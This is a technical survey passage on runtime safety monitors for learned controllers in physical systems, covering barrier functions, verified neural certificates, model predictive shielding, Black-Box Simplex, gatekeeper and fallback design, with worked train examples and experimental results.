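The function d − v²/4 works because it already accounts for the train's stopping distance, v²/4. Without it, a designer might borrow the drivers' rule of staying two seconds away from an obstacle, which gives h = d − 2v. Its rate of change is −v − 2a, so on the boundary, where h = 0, the train has to brake at v/2 or more. At 10 m/s that means 5 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter has no action to execute. The function would be valid at any speed if braking were unlimited, but with these brakes it is valid only up to 4 m/s.

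A ten-second rule, h = d − 10v, requires a deceleration of only v/10, which the brakes can deliver up to 20 m/s. But at 10 m/s it requires 100 metres, when 25 would be enough. A valid barrier function can thus be far more restrictive than the value function, and a less restrictive candidate may not be valid.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, identify the states in which the quadratic program has a solution, for linear systems with linear safety limits. For nonlinear systems with limited controls, Kim and colleagues say the main difficulty is constructing the control barrier function. One way to construct it is to derive it from a simulated fallback. Another is *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which searches among polynomials. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear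 Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method generally requires polynomial dynamics and a careful choice of terms.

Where the value function is smooth, it is a valid barrier function, because the best control never lets it decrease. Researchers have therefore combined the two ideas. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes modified value functions that, like barrier functions, are allowed to decrease while the system is far from the boundary. These modified functions still have to be computed, so they have the same grid problem as the original value function.

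### Learned certificates with a proof

A neural network can represent V or h without a grid. *DeepReach* trains one to approximate the value function of systems with many variables, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on this method. The network is quick to evaluate, but training checks the conditions only at sampled states. If the network's output is wrong at even one state between the samples, the monitor may accept an action that leads there. With a verified certificate, by contrast, a program has proved that the conditions hold at every state in the domain.

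Proving that the network satisfies the barrier condition takes the most computation. Vertovec and colleagues note that exact logical solvers perform poorly on larger networks. Their method divides the state space into small regions and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics in each one. If the bounds satisfy the barrier condition, so does the network. If they do not, the bounds may be too loose, so the method divides the region further.

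Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, released in October, alternate between training and proof. Their network has two hidden layers of 32 units and uses the reversed sign, so that V ≤ 0 marks the certified region. For a fixed fallback β, it must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- if V(s) ≤ 0, then s is safe;
- if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(f(s, β(s))) ≤ 0.

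These are the requirement that R contain only safe states and the closure premise of the safety proof. The training loop works as follows.

1. Search for states that violate a condition.
2. Retrain the network on them, and repeat until the search finds no more.
3. Call an exact verifier, which either proves both conditions or returns a violation it has found.
4. If there is a violation, add it to the training data and start again. If the verifier reaches no conclusion, continue training.

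Earlier work searched for violations by following the network's gradient, which finds isolated violations and can miss whole regions. Clement and colleagues instead use an ensemble of decision trees to map regions where violations are likely, and draw many examples from each. The search doesn't need to be perfect, because it only guides the training and the guarantee comes from the verifier.

The table compares the two searches. Of the states from which the fallback stays safe for 100 steps, the certified share is the proportion that lie in the certified region.

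| System | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, region search | Time, gradient search | Time, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

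The new search is much faster, but on the harder systems the proof still covers only some of the states the fallback could handle. The monitor intervenes unnecessarily in the others.

At runtime the monitor computes the next state and accepts the proposal if V ≤ 0 in that state. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the racing car collided in all five under its ordinary controller and in four under the fallback alone. It never collided with the monitor in place, though the monitor intervened in 58 per cent of decisions on average. A physical car also avoided six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

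The fallback collided four times, although a certified fallback that starts in its certified region should never collide. The proof applies to a network that imitates the car's motion under the fallback, and it assumes that this imitation is exact. It also treats the width of the free corridor as constant, although obstacles narrow it. The monitored car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified region, so the good result is partly due to this braking. Clement and colleagues suggest verifying the second condition with a margin to cover the imitation's error.

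Proofs can cover much larger systems when those systems are *monotone*, meaning that a larger state now never leads to a smaller one later (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*). The train is an example if we measure its position along the track. Of two trains with the same acceleration, the one that is farther along and faster stays at least as far along and as fast. If that train can stop in time, so can the other. A single check at the worst corner of a region can therefore show that the whole region is safe. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, using only queries to a simulator. The method requires every state larger than an unsafe state to be unsafe too.

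### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Scale | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | exact for the finite model | billions of states, according to Koenighofer and colleagues | the largest possible set for the model |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | up to the error of the grid | about four variables, more if the system splits into parts | the largest possible set, less a margin for error |
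| Barrier function | exact if the function is valid under the limits on the controls | no grid, but proving validity is hard | depends on the function; can be far too strict |
| Verified neural certificate | every state in the modelled domain | six variables in general, thousands for monotone systems | 45 to 97 per cent of the fallback's recoverable states in the October 2026 tests |

A game suits requirements that depend on past events and a few discrete facts, such as the valve's three-second rule. It can handle billions of states, but five continuous variables with 100 grid points each already produce ten billion. For a vehicle with three or four continuous variables, a grid is a better choice because it approaches the largest possible set of recoverable states and handles disturbances directly. Barrier functions are a good choice when an engineer already knows a valid one, or when abrupt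 switching would itself do harm, as it could to standing passengers.

According to Miller and colleagues, all three approaches can guarantee safety, but only shielding can also optimise another goal. A barrier filter makes the smallest change to the present action, even if a larger change now would avoid a longer detour later.

In each case, the set is computed for one particular model and requirement. The train's formula uses only the distance to the limit, so it remains valid if the limit moves. When a drone enters an unfamiliar room, however, the new walls change the safe set, so a set computed for the old room no longer applies.

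## Testing the fallback by simulation at every step

At each decision, a monitor only has to check whether the proposed action would lead to a recoverable state, so it does not need the whole set of recoverable states. It can simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accept the action only if the simulated system stays safe and ends in the terminal set. The monitor runs a new simulation at each decision, so when a drone has just entered an unfamiliar room, the simulation can include the walls its sensors have detected there.

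### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's *model predictive shielding* is the simplest version of this idea. For a proposed action a in a state s, the monitor computes the next state f(s, a) and passes it to a procedure named IsRecoverable. If the procedure returns true, the system executes a. Otherwise it executes β(s). IsRecoverable runs the following loop at most N times, where x is the simulated state:

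1. If x is in the terminal set T, return true.
2. If x is not in the safe set S, return false.
3. Replace x with f(x, β(x)), the state after one step of the fallback.

Once the simulation reaches T, it can stop, because the fallback keeps the system there. If the simulation neither reaches T nor leaves S within N rounds, the procedure returns false, because what would happen after that is unknown.

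The table follows the loop for a train at 10 m/s whose driver proposes to accelerate.

| Round | 41 m left before accelerating | 40 m left before accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 m, 11 m/s | 29.5 m, 11 m/s |
| 2 | 20.5 m, 9 m/s | 19.5 m, 9 m/s |
| 3 | 12.5 m, 7 m/s | 11.5 m, 7 m/s |
| 4 | 6.5 m, 5 m/s | 5.5 m, 5 m/s |
| 5 | 2.5 m, 3 m/s | 1.5 m, 3 m/s |
| 6 | 0.5 m, 1 m/s | 0.5 m past the limit: return false |
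| 7 | 0.25 m, standing: return true | |

The results agree with the threshold of 40.75 metres, although the monitor never used the formula. With a horizon of N = 5, it would have rejected acceleration at 41 metres too.

Each decision takes at most N steps of simulation, so computation time grows linearly with the horizon. An extra state variable makes each step a little slower, whereas it would multiply the size of a grid by 100. If the simulation takes too long, the monitor can stop it and return false. This is safe because the fallback then acts in the current state, which an earlier check showed to be recoverable.

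Bastani's theorem states that if a system starts in T, it stays safe under this monitor, whatever the learned policy proposes. This follows from the general induction, with R as the set of states for which IsRecoverable returns true. From any such state, one step of the fallback either keeps the system in T or brings it one step closer to T. The theorem assumes known dynamics without disturbances, so a single simulation shows the only possible future. Later versions of the method handle disturbances by bounding or sampling the possible futures.

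Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy kept the pole up without the shield, and adding the shield only reduced the distance the cart travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost all the states the learned policy visited were unsafe, while the shielded cart visited no unsafe states. A shield with a horizon of zero was also safe, but the cart hardly moved.

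### Storing a plan that has passed the check

A traditional Simplex design requires verifying the baseline controller in advance. Much of that verification is unnecessary if the monitor checks each recovery before relying on it. Bastani therefore allows the part of the fallback that leads to T to be a neural network, but the part that acts inside T still needs a guarantee.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do not require the baseline controller to be correct or to always answer, because the decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked.

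1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a retreat.
3. The decision module checks whether the sequence is *permanently safe*. The system must stay safe while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever, whatever the disturbances.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one remains.
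5. The system executes the first stored command, and the module deletes it unless it is the only one left.

At 10 m/s with 41 metres left, the train's module might store "accelerate, then brake six times". The train accelerates. If the driver then asks to accelerate again, the new sequence fails the check, and the train executes the first stored "brake". It would do the same if the baseline controller had crashed in the meantime. In model predictive shielding, by contrast, the fallback's program has to produce a command when one is needed.

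The safety theorem requires a permanently safe sequence for the initial state and a decision module that accepts only permanently safe sequences. The system then stays safe no matter what either controller outputs, because the module never replaces a safe sequence with an unsafe one. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, remark that it should be much easier to provide one initial sequence than a controller that works from every state.

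A *transparency* theorem also shows that the untrusted controller stays in control throughout if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves at least one permanently safe continuation, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Unlike a policy, a fixed list of stored commands cannot respond to events, such as a signal that shows which of two tracks is clear. It also cannot correct for disturbances, so the range of states the system might be in grows, and the module must check all of them. Mehmood and colleagues ran this check in about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots with a total of 28 state variables.

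Those robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, which the experimenters cut short so that it would sometimes produce unsafe plans. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The other case study uses simulated F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consists of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks compress a table of hundreds of gigabytes and give advice about one other aircraft at a time. When three aircraft followed this advice directly, two came within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500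 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet with much smaller detours. Fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and crossed in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

A sequence passes the aircraft check only if it ends with the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. If they then fly straight at constant speed, the distances between them can only grow, so these states take the place of a terminal set. The simulation could be too slow in practice. It runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so on a single processor it would run less than four times faster for fifteen. It could then look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions.

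With many agents, rejecting a whole sequence because two of them conflict is wasteful. In Sheikhi and colleagues' tests, large groups of robots switched back and forth between crossing the circle and retreating from it, without making progress. Over 20 runs with twelve robots, an average of only 8 per cent of the robots arrived, and with thirteen or more none did. Returning robots to their stored commands one at a time until the combined plan passes the check raised the share of arrivals to 99 per cent for twelve robots and from zero to 59 per cent for sixteen. This requires several checks per decision, but if time runs out, the system can still use the stored plan for every robot.

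### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* extends model predictive safety certification from linear to nonlinear systems. Like that method, it searches for a new plan at each step instead of using a fixed fallback, and it corrects the proposal if no plan begins with it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as an optimisation problem. For a proposal a in state s, and ignoring errors in the model, the filter chooses actions a₀, …, a_(N−1) to

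minimise ‖a − a₀‖ subject to x₀ = s, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, a_i), x_i ∈ S and x_N ∈ T,

with every action within its limits. The filter executes a₀, which equals a if some valid plan starts with a.

Suppose the train can choose any acceleration between −2 and 1 m/s² and is 35 metres from the limit at 10 m/s. If the driver asks for full acceleration, the filter holds the speed instead. At the next step, the train then has exactly the 25 metres it needs to stop, and any acceleration above zero would leave too little. A shield with full braking as its fallback would reject the same request and brake at 2 m/s².

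Wabersich and Zeilinger require less of T than we have so far. A known policy must keep the system safe from every state in T, but the system may leave T. The usual proof of recursive feasibility extends the old plan by one step inside T, so it does not apply here, and a full-length plan may exist at one step but not at the next. When this happens, the filter plans with a horizon of N − 1, for which the rest of the old plan is always a solution. It keeps shortening the horizon until it finds a new full-length plan or the system reaches T.

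The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The filter learned its model of the pendulum from data, starting with little data beyond the hanging position. It tightened the constraints to allow for errors and rejected plans that passed through states where the model was too uncertain. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion in all, the pendulum stood upright and had never broken a constraint. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the constraints.

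A small error in the model can put the system in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case. It allows constraint violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution, and it guides the system back to states where the original problem has one.

### Choosing when to switch

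Shielding simulates the untrusted policy for a single step before the fallback takes over. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) lets the monitor choose a later time for the switch. A candidate plan follows the untrusted planner for a time τ and the fallback from then on. It is valid if the simulated system stays safe and reaches T. The monitor tries values of τ from the longest down to zero and commits to the first valid plan. If it finds none, it keeps the last plan it committed to. That plan already ends with a retreat into T, so the system stays safe even if the monitor never finds another valid plan.

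The gain is clearest when the fallback is weak. In the earlier train example, the fallback brakes at only 1 m/s², and the train is 60 metres from the limit, moving at 10 m/s. The learned driver plans to accelerate for one second and then brake fully.

| Switch to the fallback after | Distance left | Speed | Distance the gentle brakes need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 49.5 m | 11 m/s | 60.5 m |
| 2 s | 39.5 m | 9 m/s | 40.5 m |
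| 3 s | 31.5 m | 7 m/s | 24.5 m |

Shielding considers only the first row, so it rejects the acceleration. Gatekeeper accepts the plan because a switch after three seconds works.

However, this acceptance depends on what the driver does in the next two seconds. If the driver accelerated again instead of braking, the gentle fallback could no longer stop the train. In Agrawal and colleagues' design, a separate controller always follows the committed plan, so it does no harm if the planner later produces a different one. A simpler implementation that lets the policy carry on requires the policy to behave exactly as it did in the simulation, which a policy that picks its actions partly at random may not do.

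Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter that follows the edge of a spreading wildfire. The fallback flies directly away from the fire, and the terminal set consists of states in which the helicopter is far enough from the fire and moving away fast enough. This works because the fire's maximum speed is known and the helicopter is faster. The guarantee also assumes that once the sensors classify a place as safe, they never withdraw that classification. The table compares gatekeeper with the planner alone, FASTER (which plans its retreats using a simplified linear model), and a filter that blends the planner's commands with the fallback's. The targets were a distance of 100 metres and a speed of 15 m/s.

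| Method | Smallest distance to the fire | Mean distance | Mean speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | enters the fire three times |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | safe, but gets trapped in a pocket |
| Blending filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | safe, but slow and far away |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | safe |

With ten values of τ, a decision took a median of 3.4 milliseconds. Agrawal and colleagues also flew a physical quadrotor among obstacles that it detected during the flight.

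Gatekeeper checks plans with a wider margin than safety alone requires. If the margin were just wide enough for the current plan, the vehicle might be unable to commit to a new one after disturbances pushed it off course. It would remain safe, but it would follow its last plan into the retreat and stay there.

### Barrier functions from a simulated fallback

A control barrier function can also be computed by simulation. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulate the fallback from the current state s for a fixed time. They define h(s) as the smaller of the lowest safety margin along the way and the margin by which the system ends inside T. The fallback reaches T safely in that time exactly when h(s) ≥ 0. For a vehicle that brakes before a fixed limit, the simulation gives the familiar formula, which for the train is h = d − v²/4.

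As with other barrier functions, a quadratic program then finds the permitted action closest to the proposal. The system usually never executes the fallback, which only determines the constraints, one for each sampled moment of the simulated retreat. Chen and colleagues prove that the program always has a solution when h(s) ≥ 0, which a hand-written barrier function does not guarantee when controls are limited. The fallback's own action always satisfies the constraints, because following the fallback leaves the predicted retreat unchanged and uses up none of the margin.

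To set up the constraints, the filter must compute how a small change in the current state would alter the whole fallback trajectory. For a system with n variables, this means simulating n² additional quantities alongside the state. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a good fallback gave a safe set close to the largest possible one for many practical problems.

### Measuring permissiveness

These monitors can all be sound and still differ greatly in how often they intervene. Kim and colleagues compare them by the *filter-inactive set*, which contains the states where the monitor leaves the untrusted policy alone:

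I = {s ∈ S : the monitored system's action in s is the one the untrusted policy proposes}.

A monitor is more permissive when this set is larger, but the set also depends on the untrusted policy. At 10 m/s, the train's shield is inactive at distances of 40.75 metres or more if the driver accelerates, and at 35 metres or more if the driver holds the speed. A fair comparison of monitors therefore uses the same untrusted policy, fallback and terminal set.

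In April 2026, Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper is inactive in every state where shielding is inactive, provided that gatekeeper's longest switching time is at least one decision interval. This holds because shielding tests one switching time and gatekeeper tests that one and others, which makes shielding a special case of gatekeeper.

The relation to backup barrier functions is weaker. If the barrier filter is inactive in a state and in all nearby recoverable states, gatekeeper is also inactive in that state. The untrusted policy can then run unaltered for at least a short time without leaving the recoverable set, so a switch to the fallback at the end of that time is valid. At the edge of the barrier filter's inactive set, there may be no such period, so gatekeeper can be active where the barrier filter is not.

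It can also fail if gatekeeper tries only a few switching times. Suppose the train is at 10 m/s with 40.5 metres left, and the driver always accelerates. A barrier filter with α(h) = h does not intervene yet, because h is 15.5 metres, so the filter lets it fall by up to 15.5 metres per second, and accelerating reduces it by 15. Switching to the brakes after half a second would be safe, but after a full second the train would have 30 metres left and need 30.25 to stop. A gatekeeper that checks only whole-second switching times therefore intervenes where the barrier filter does not.

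### The cost of judging by an immediate retreat

Kim and colleagues also simulated the three filters on two driving tasks, with five random starting positions for each. In one task, a robot must travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drives the robot into a pocket at the side, out of the obstacle's way. In the other task, a car follows a clear motorway lane at 10 m/s. A slower or faster vehicle may occupy the next lane, and the fallback moves the car to an empty lane on the far side of that one.

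| Task | Filter | Steps with the untrusted policy in control | Reached the goal | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Corridor | model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Motorway | backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 ms |
| Motorway | model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 ms |
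| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 ms |

In the corridor, the barrier filter and the shield sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Both filters turned the robot around at the last point from which it could get back to the pocket in time, even when it could have reached the goal before the obstacle arrived. The robot can also stay safely at the goal, but it never reaches the goal in a test that switches to the retreat almost at once. Gatekeeper kept the robot in the pocket while the obstacle passed, then let it go after finding a plan that switched late enough for the robot to reach the goal.

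On the motorway, the car's own lane was clear, so it could have driven on. But to reach the fallback's lane, it had to cross the lane with the other vehicle. A filter that requires an immediate way out makes the car change lanes unnecessarily, before the other vehicle blocks the route. Gatekeeper found that the car could stay in its lane for six seconds and change afterwards if necessary.

Kim and colleagues call this problem *safety evaluation on backup*. The filter evaluates the untrusted policy by checking whether switching to the fallback would work, rather than whether the policy itself would stay safe. The planner that Banerjee and colleagues added to shielding reduces the same kind of loss.

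These results show that the problem can determine whether a task succeeds, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. The comparison used only five runs per task, its tasks suit a late switch to the fallback, and Panagou co-wrote both the gatekeeper paper and the comparison.

The longer search takes more computing time. In the corridor, gatekeeper could try up to 100 switching times, and a decision took about eight times as long as with shielding. The simulations are independent, so running them in parallel cut the time to 1.3 milliseconds, the same as for shielding. On the motorway, even the sequential version was fast, because the longest switching time always passed the check and the search ended after one simulation. A shorter or coarser search saves time but makes gatekeeper behave much like shielding.

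A late switch also requires the model to predict further ahead. To approve the longest plans in the corridor, gatekeeper had to predict the obstacle's movements for 22 seconds, ten under the untrusted policy and twelve under the fallback. Shielding needed predictions for only one decision interval of 0.1 seconds and the twelve seconds of fallback. In a simulation the obstacle moves as predicted, but a pedestrian might not, and a bound that covers everything a pedestrian could do in 22 seconds may rule out every plan.

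All three filters also intervene more often when the fallback is weak. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives bounds on how far gatekeeper's path can fall short of the best one, and examines how the choice of fallback and terminal set affects those bounds. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) identifies the main challenge for backup barrier functions as finding a valid pair of fallback and terminal set.

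## What a policy must do to count as a fallback

Each test so far depends on already having a fallback. Finding one can be harder than building the monitor, because the fallback determines which states are recoverable and there is no backup if it fails.

### Four requirements

A policy β can serve as the fallback for a terminal set T and a set R of recoverable states if

- from every state in R, it brings the system into T within finitely many steps and only through safe states;
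- once the system is in T, it keeps the system there, whatever the disturbances;
- R contains every state in which the monitor may hand over control;
- it is simple enough for someone to check the other three requirements.

To prove that the fallback reaches T, we can use a countdown instead of simulating the fallback from every possible start. A countdown is a whole number that is zero only in T and falls by at least one with each step of the fallback. For the train, v/2 rounded up works, because braking reduces the speed by 2 m/s every second. A train moving at 11 m/s therefore stops within six seconds.

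The requirement about handovers is easy to underestimate because the untrusted policy influences where they happen. Engineers may have tried the fallback mostly from ordinary states, while a driver in a hurry will bring the train to the edge of R. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) allows a fallback with memory in the form of internal modes, such as "valve open" and "valve closed". Its monitor checks the plant's state and the fallback's mode together, because a water level that is recoverable in one mode may not be in the other. In SOTER, Desai and colleagues also require the safe controller to drive the same outputs as the untrusted one and to run at least once in every decision period.

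### A part that recovers and a part that holds

Designers often build the fallback from two simpler policies:

β(s) = β_hold(s) if s is in T, and β_rec(s) otherwise.

The train uses its brakes for both recovery and holding, but a drone recovers by flying to a landing place and holds by keeping its motors off. As in Bastani's shield, a monitor can check recovery by simulation, but holding needs a proof.

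In an experiment by Maderbacher and colleagues with a simulated racing car, the fallback initially consisted of almost nothing but a holding part. It stopped the car if the car was within one unit of the centre line and pointed along the road. Stopping was trivially safe because the simulated car could change speed instantly. Whenever the untrusted controller steered towards a state that the fallback did not cover, a program searched for a *patch*, a short sequence of steering commands leading back to a covered state. Each candidate patch turned the car to one heading for a while and then to another, which is enough for most U-shaped and S-shaped turns. The program then computed every position the car could reach under the patch and added the patch to the fallback if all of them were safe.

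Over ten simulated laps, the search took 4 hours on a model of the Spielberg circuit and 18 hours on Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend building the patches in a simulator before deployment.

### Stopping, hovering, pulling up and going back

Stopping is the easiest fallback to check. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use it for a small rover that needs 20 centimetres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. They also study an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The device cannot undo an excessive dose, so the strongest safety measure is to switch off the pump. A state is recoverable if, once the pump is off, blood glucose never falls below 4 mmol/L, the lower end of the safe range. But a patient who gets no insulin will eventually exceed the upper end, 11 mmol/L. Switching off the pump therefore protects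 only against too much insulin, and the ordinary controller has to take over again before long.

Hovering keeps a drone in place only while its battery lasts. SOTER therefore gives the battery its own monitor, with a fallback that lands the drone. Let b be the charge, c the most the drone could use in two decision periods, and L the charge it needs to land from its greatest height. The fallback takes over when

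b − c < L.

If landing takes up to 12 per cent of the charge and c is 3 per cent, the drone lands once its charge drops below 15 per cent. Basing L on the greatest height makes a low-flying drone land earlier than necessary, but lets engineers compute L in advance.

An aircraft that pulls up gains height and time without reaching a state in which it can stay for good. Other manoeuvres in flight suit particular dangers. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, verify three of them for uncrewed aircraft at NASA. An aircraft following another slows to its minimum speed, and one leaving its assigned airspace turns back. The third moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, without losing any forward speed. Its untrusted controller may stay in charge while the gap between the two aircraft exceeds

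D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

Here D is the required separation, V the top speed of each aircraft, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. Moving D metres sideways takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the gap closes at up to 2V. With D = 50 m, V = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 1 s, the fallback has to take over when the aircraft are 290 metres apart. This fallback hardly delays the mission, but it depends on the other aircraft continuing to fly straight.

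A fallback can also return to a state the system has already visited. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, use this idea for systems without a specified safe set. They assume that no action leads out of an unsafe state, as with a robot that has overturned and cannot right itself. If the present state is safe and a simulator finds a way back to it from the next state, the next state must also be safe.

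1. Simulate the proposed action to find the next state.
2. Sample sequences of actions, looking for one that returns to within a distance δ of the present state.
3. If there is one, execute the proposal and keep the sequence as a way back.
4. Otherwise ask the policy for another action, and abort the run after a set number of failures.

If a robot can go from one state to another and return to exactly where it started, it can repeat the loop forever. The states on the loop therefore also form an invariant set, and all of them are safe. When δ is greater than zero, the robot may not return to exactly the same state, so the argument is only approximate.

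Pflueger and Everett tested the monitor on 300,000 random runs of ten steps among obstacles, and it never accepted an unsafe state. It wrongly rejected 27,974 safe states with δ = 0.15 and 264,064 with δ = 0.075. In a pole-balancing task, an agent without a monitor broke the limit in 77 per cent of its training episodes, while the monitored agent never broke it and ended with nearly the same reward.

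The method does not suit the train, which has no reverse gear. Adding one would not help, because the train could then back out of the forbidden stretch, and the method requires unsafe states to be permanent.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller that issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person switched it on again. This suited software upgrades, where such a command pointed to a bug. For a learned policy, one rejected action near an obstacle is only weak evidence that the policy will fail on the rest of the route, and the mission ends if the fallback keeps control.

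A monitor that decides anew each cycle returns control automatically, but may do so too soon. Suppose the train is moving at 10 m/s, 40 metres from the limit, and the driver always asks to accelerate. The monitor brakes for one second, allows acceleration for one second, brakes for four, allows acceleration for one more, and then brakes until the train stops at the limit. The train is safe throughout, but the switching throws its passengers back and forth.

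The remedy is *hysteresis*, which means requiring a larger margin to return control than to keep it. One version returns control only when the driver could accelerate for m seconds and the brakes would still stop the train in time:

d ≥ mv + m²/2 + (v + m)²/4.

With m = 1 this is the acceptance test. The table shows when the driver first regains control.

| m | What the fallback does from 10 m/s with 40 m left |
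|---|---|
| 1 | brakes for one second and returns control at 8 m/s with 31 m left |
| 2 | brakes for three seconds and returns control at 4 m/s with 19 m left |
| 4 | brakes to a standstill 15 m before the limit, then returns control |
| 5 | brakes to a standstill 15 m before the limit and never returns control |

With m = 5, a stationary train needs 18.75 metres to meet the condition. It has only 15, and braking cannot increase that distance. A return rule can therefore be too strict for a fallback that only stops.

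SOTER's rules guard against both problems. Desai and colleagues define a set of "safer" states, from which no sequence of actions can, within two decision periods, leave the region the safe controller can handle. Control returns to the untrusted controller only in these states, so it keeps control for at least one period. The safe controller must reach such a state within a finite time, which rules out the deadlock with m = 5. Programmers choose the set of safer states and the length of the period. A larger set gives the untrusted controller more time in control but makes switching back and forth more likely.

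Slagel and colleagues have a machine-checked proof rule for systems that return control. They prove separately that the fallback can restore the condition for returning control, but they use a diamond formula, which shows only that at least one run restores it, whereas SOTER requires this of every run.

In Desai and colleagues' flight test between four points, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 14 under SOTER and 24 with the safe controller alone. They also simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted controllers were in charge for more than 96 per cent of the time, and safe controllers took over 109 times and averted a possible failure. But the drone crashed 34 times. In each crash the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough, so even a correct fallback can fail if it starts late.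 They expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, but this has not been tested.

### Learning from a rejected action

Phan and colleagues give the Neural Simplex architecture two rules for returning control to the learned policy. One simulates the learned policy for a fixed time and returns control if the monitor would not have to step in. A wrong prediction is harmless because the monitor still checks every action and would at worst switch back to the fallback. The other returns control only at a certain distance from the switching boundary. At full speed the rover's fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. To reach that distance, the fallback brakes, picks a random safe heading, turns and drives slowly away from the obstacle until it can return control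 or has to brake again.

Returning control to a policy that repeats its mistake achieves little, so Phan and colleagues retrain the network while the fallback drives. At each step the network proposes an action that the rover does not execute. A simulation computes the result, and the training algorithm penalises any action the monitor would have rejected. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a monitor from 1,000 starting positions.

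| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |

The network first became safer while more of its runs got nowhere, and it improved on all three measures only later. Even three million more steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles never changed, so the figures mostly measure learning about one particular course.

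### Enlarging the recoverable region

The monitor sometimes intervenes only because its set R is smaller than the set of states the fallback can handle. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge R as the system runs. When a proposal would lead outside R, their program computes where the fallback would take the system from there. If every path stays safe and either ends in R or settles into an invariant set of its own, the program adds all the states on those paths to R. The safety proof still holds because the fallback never leads out of the enlarged set. The program searches for a patch only if this check fails.

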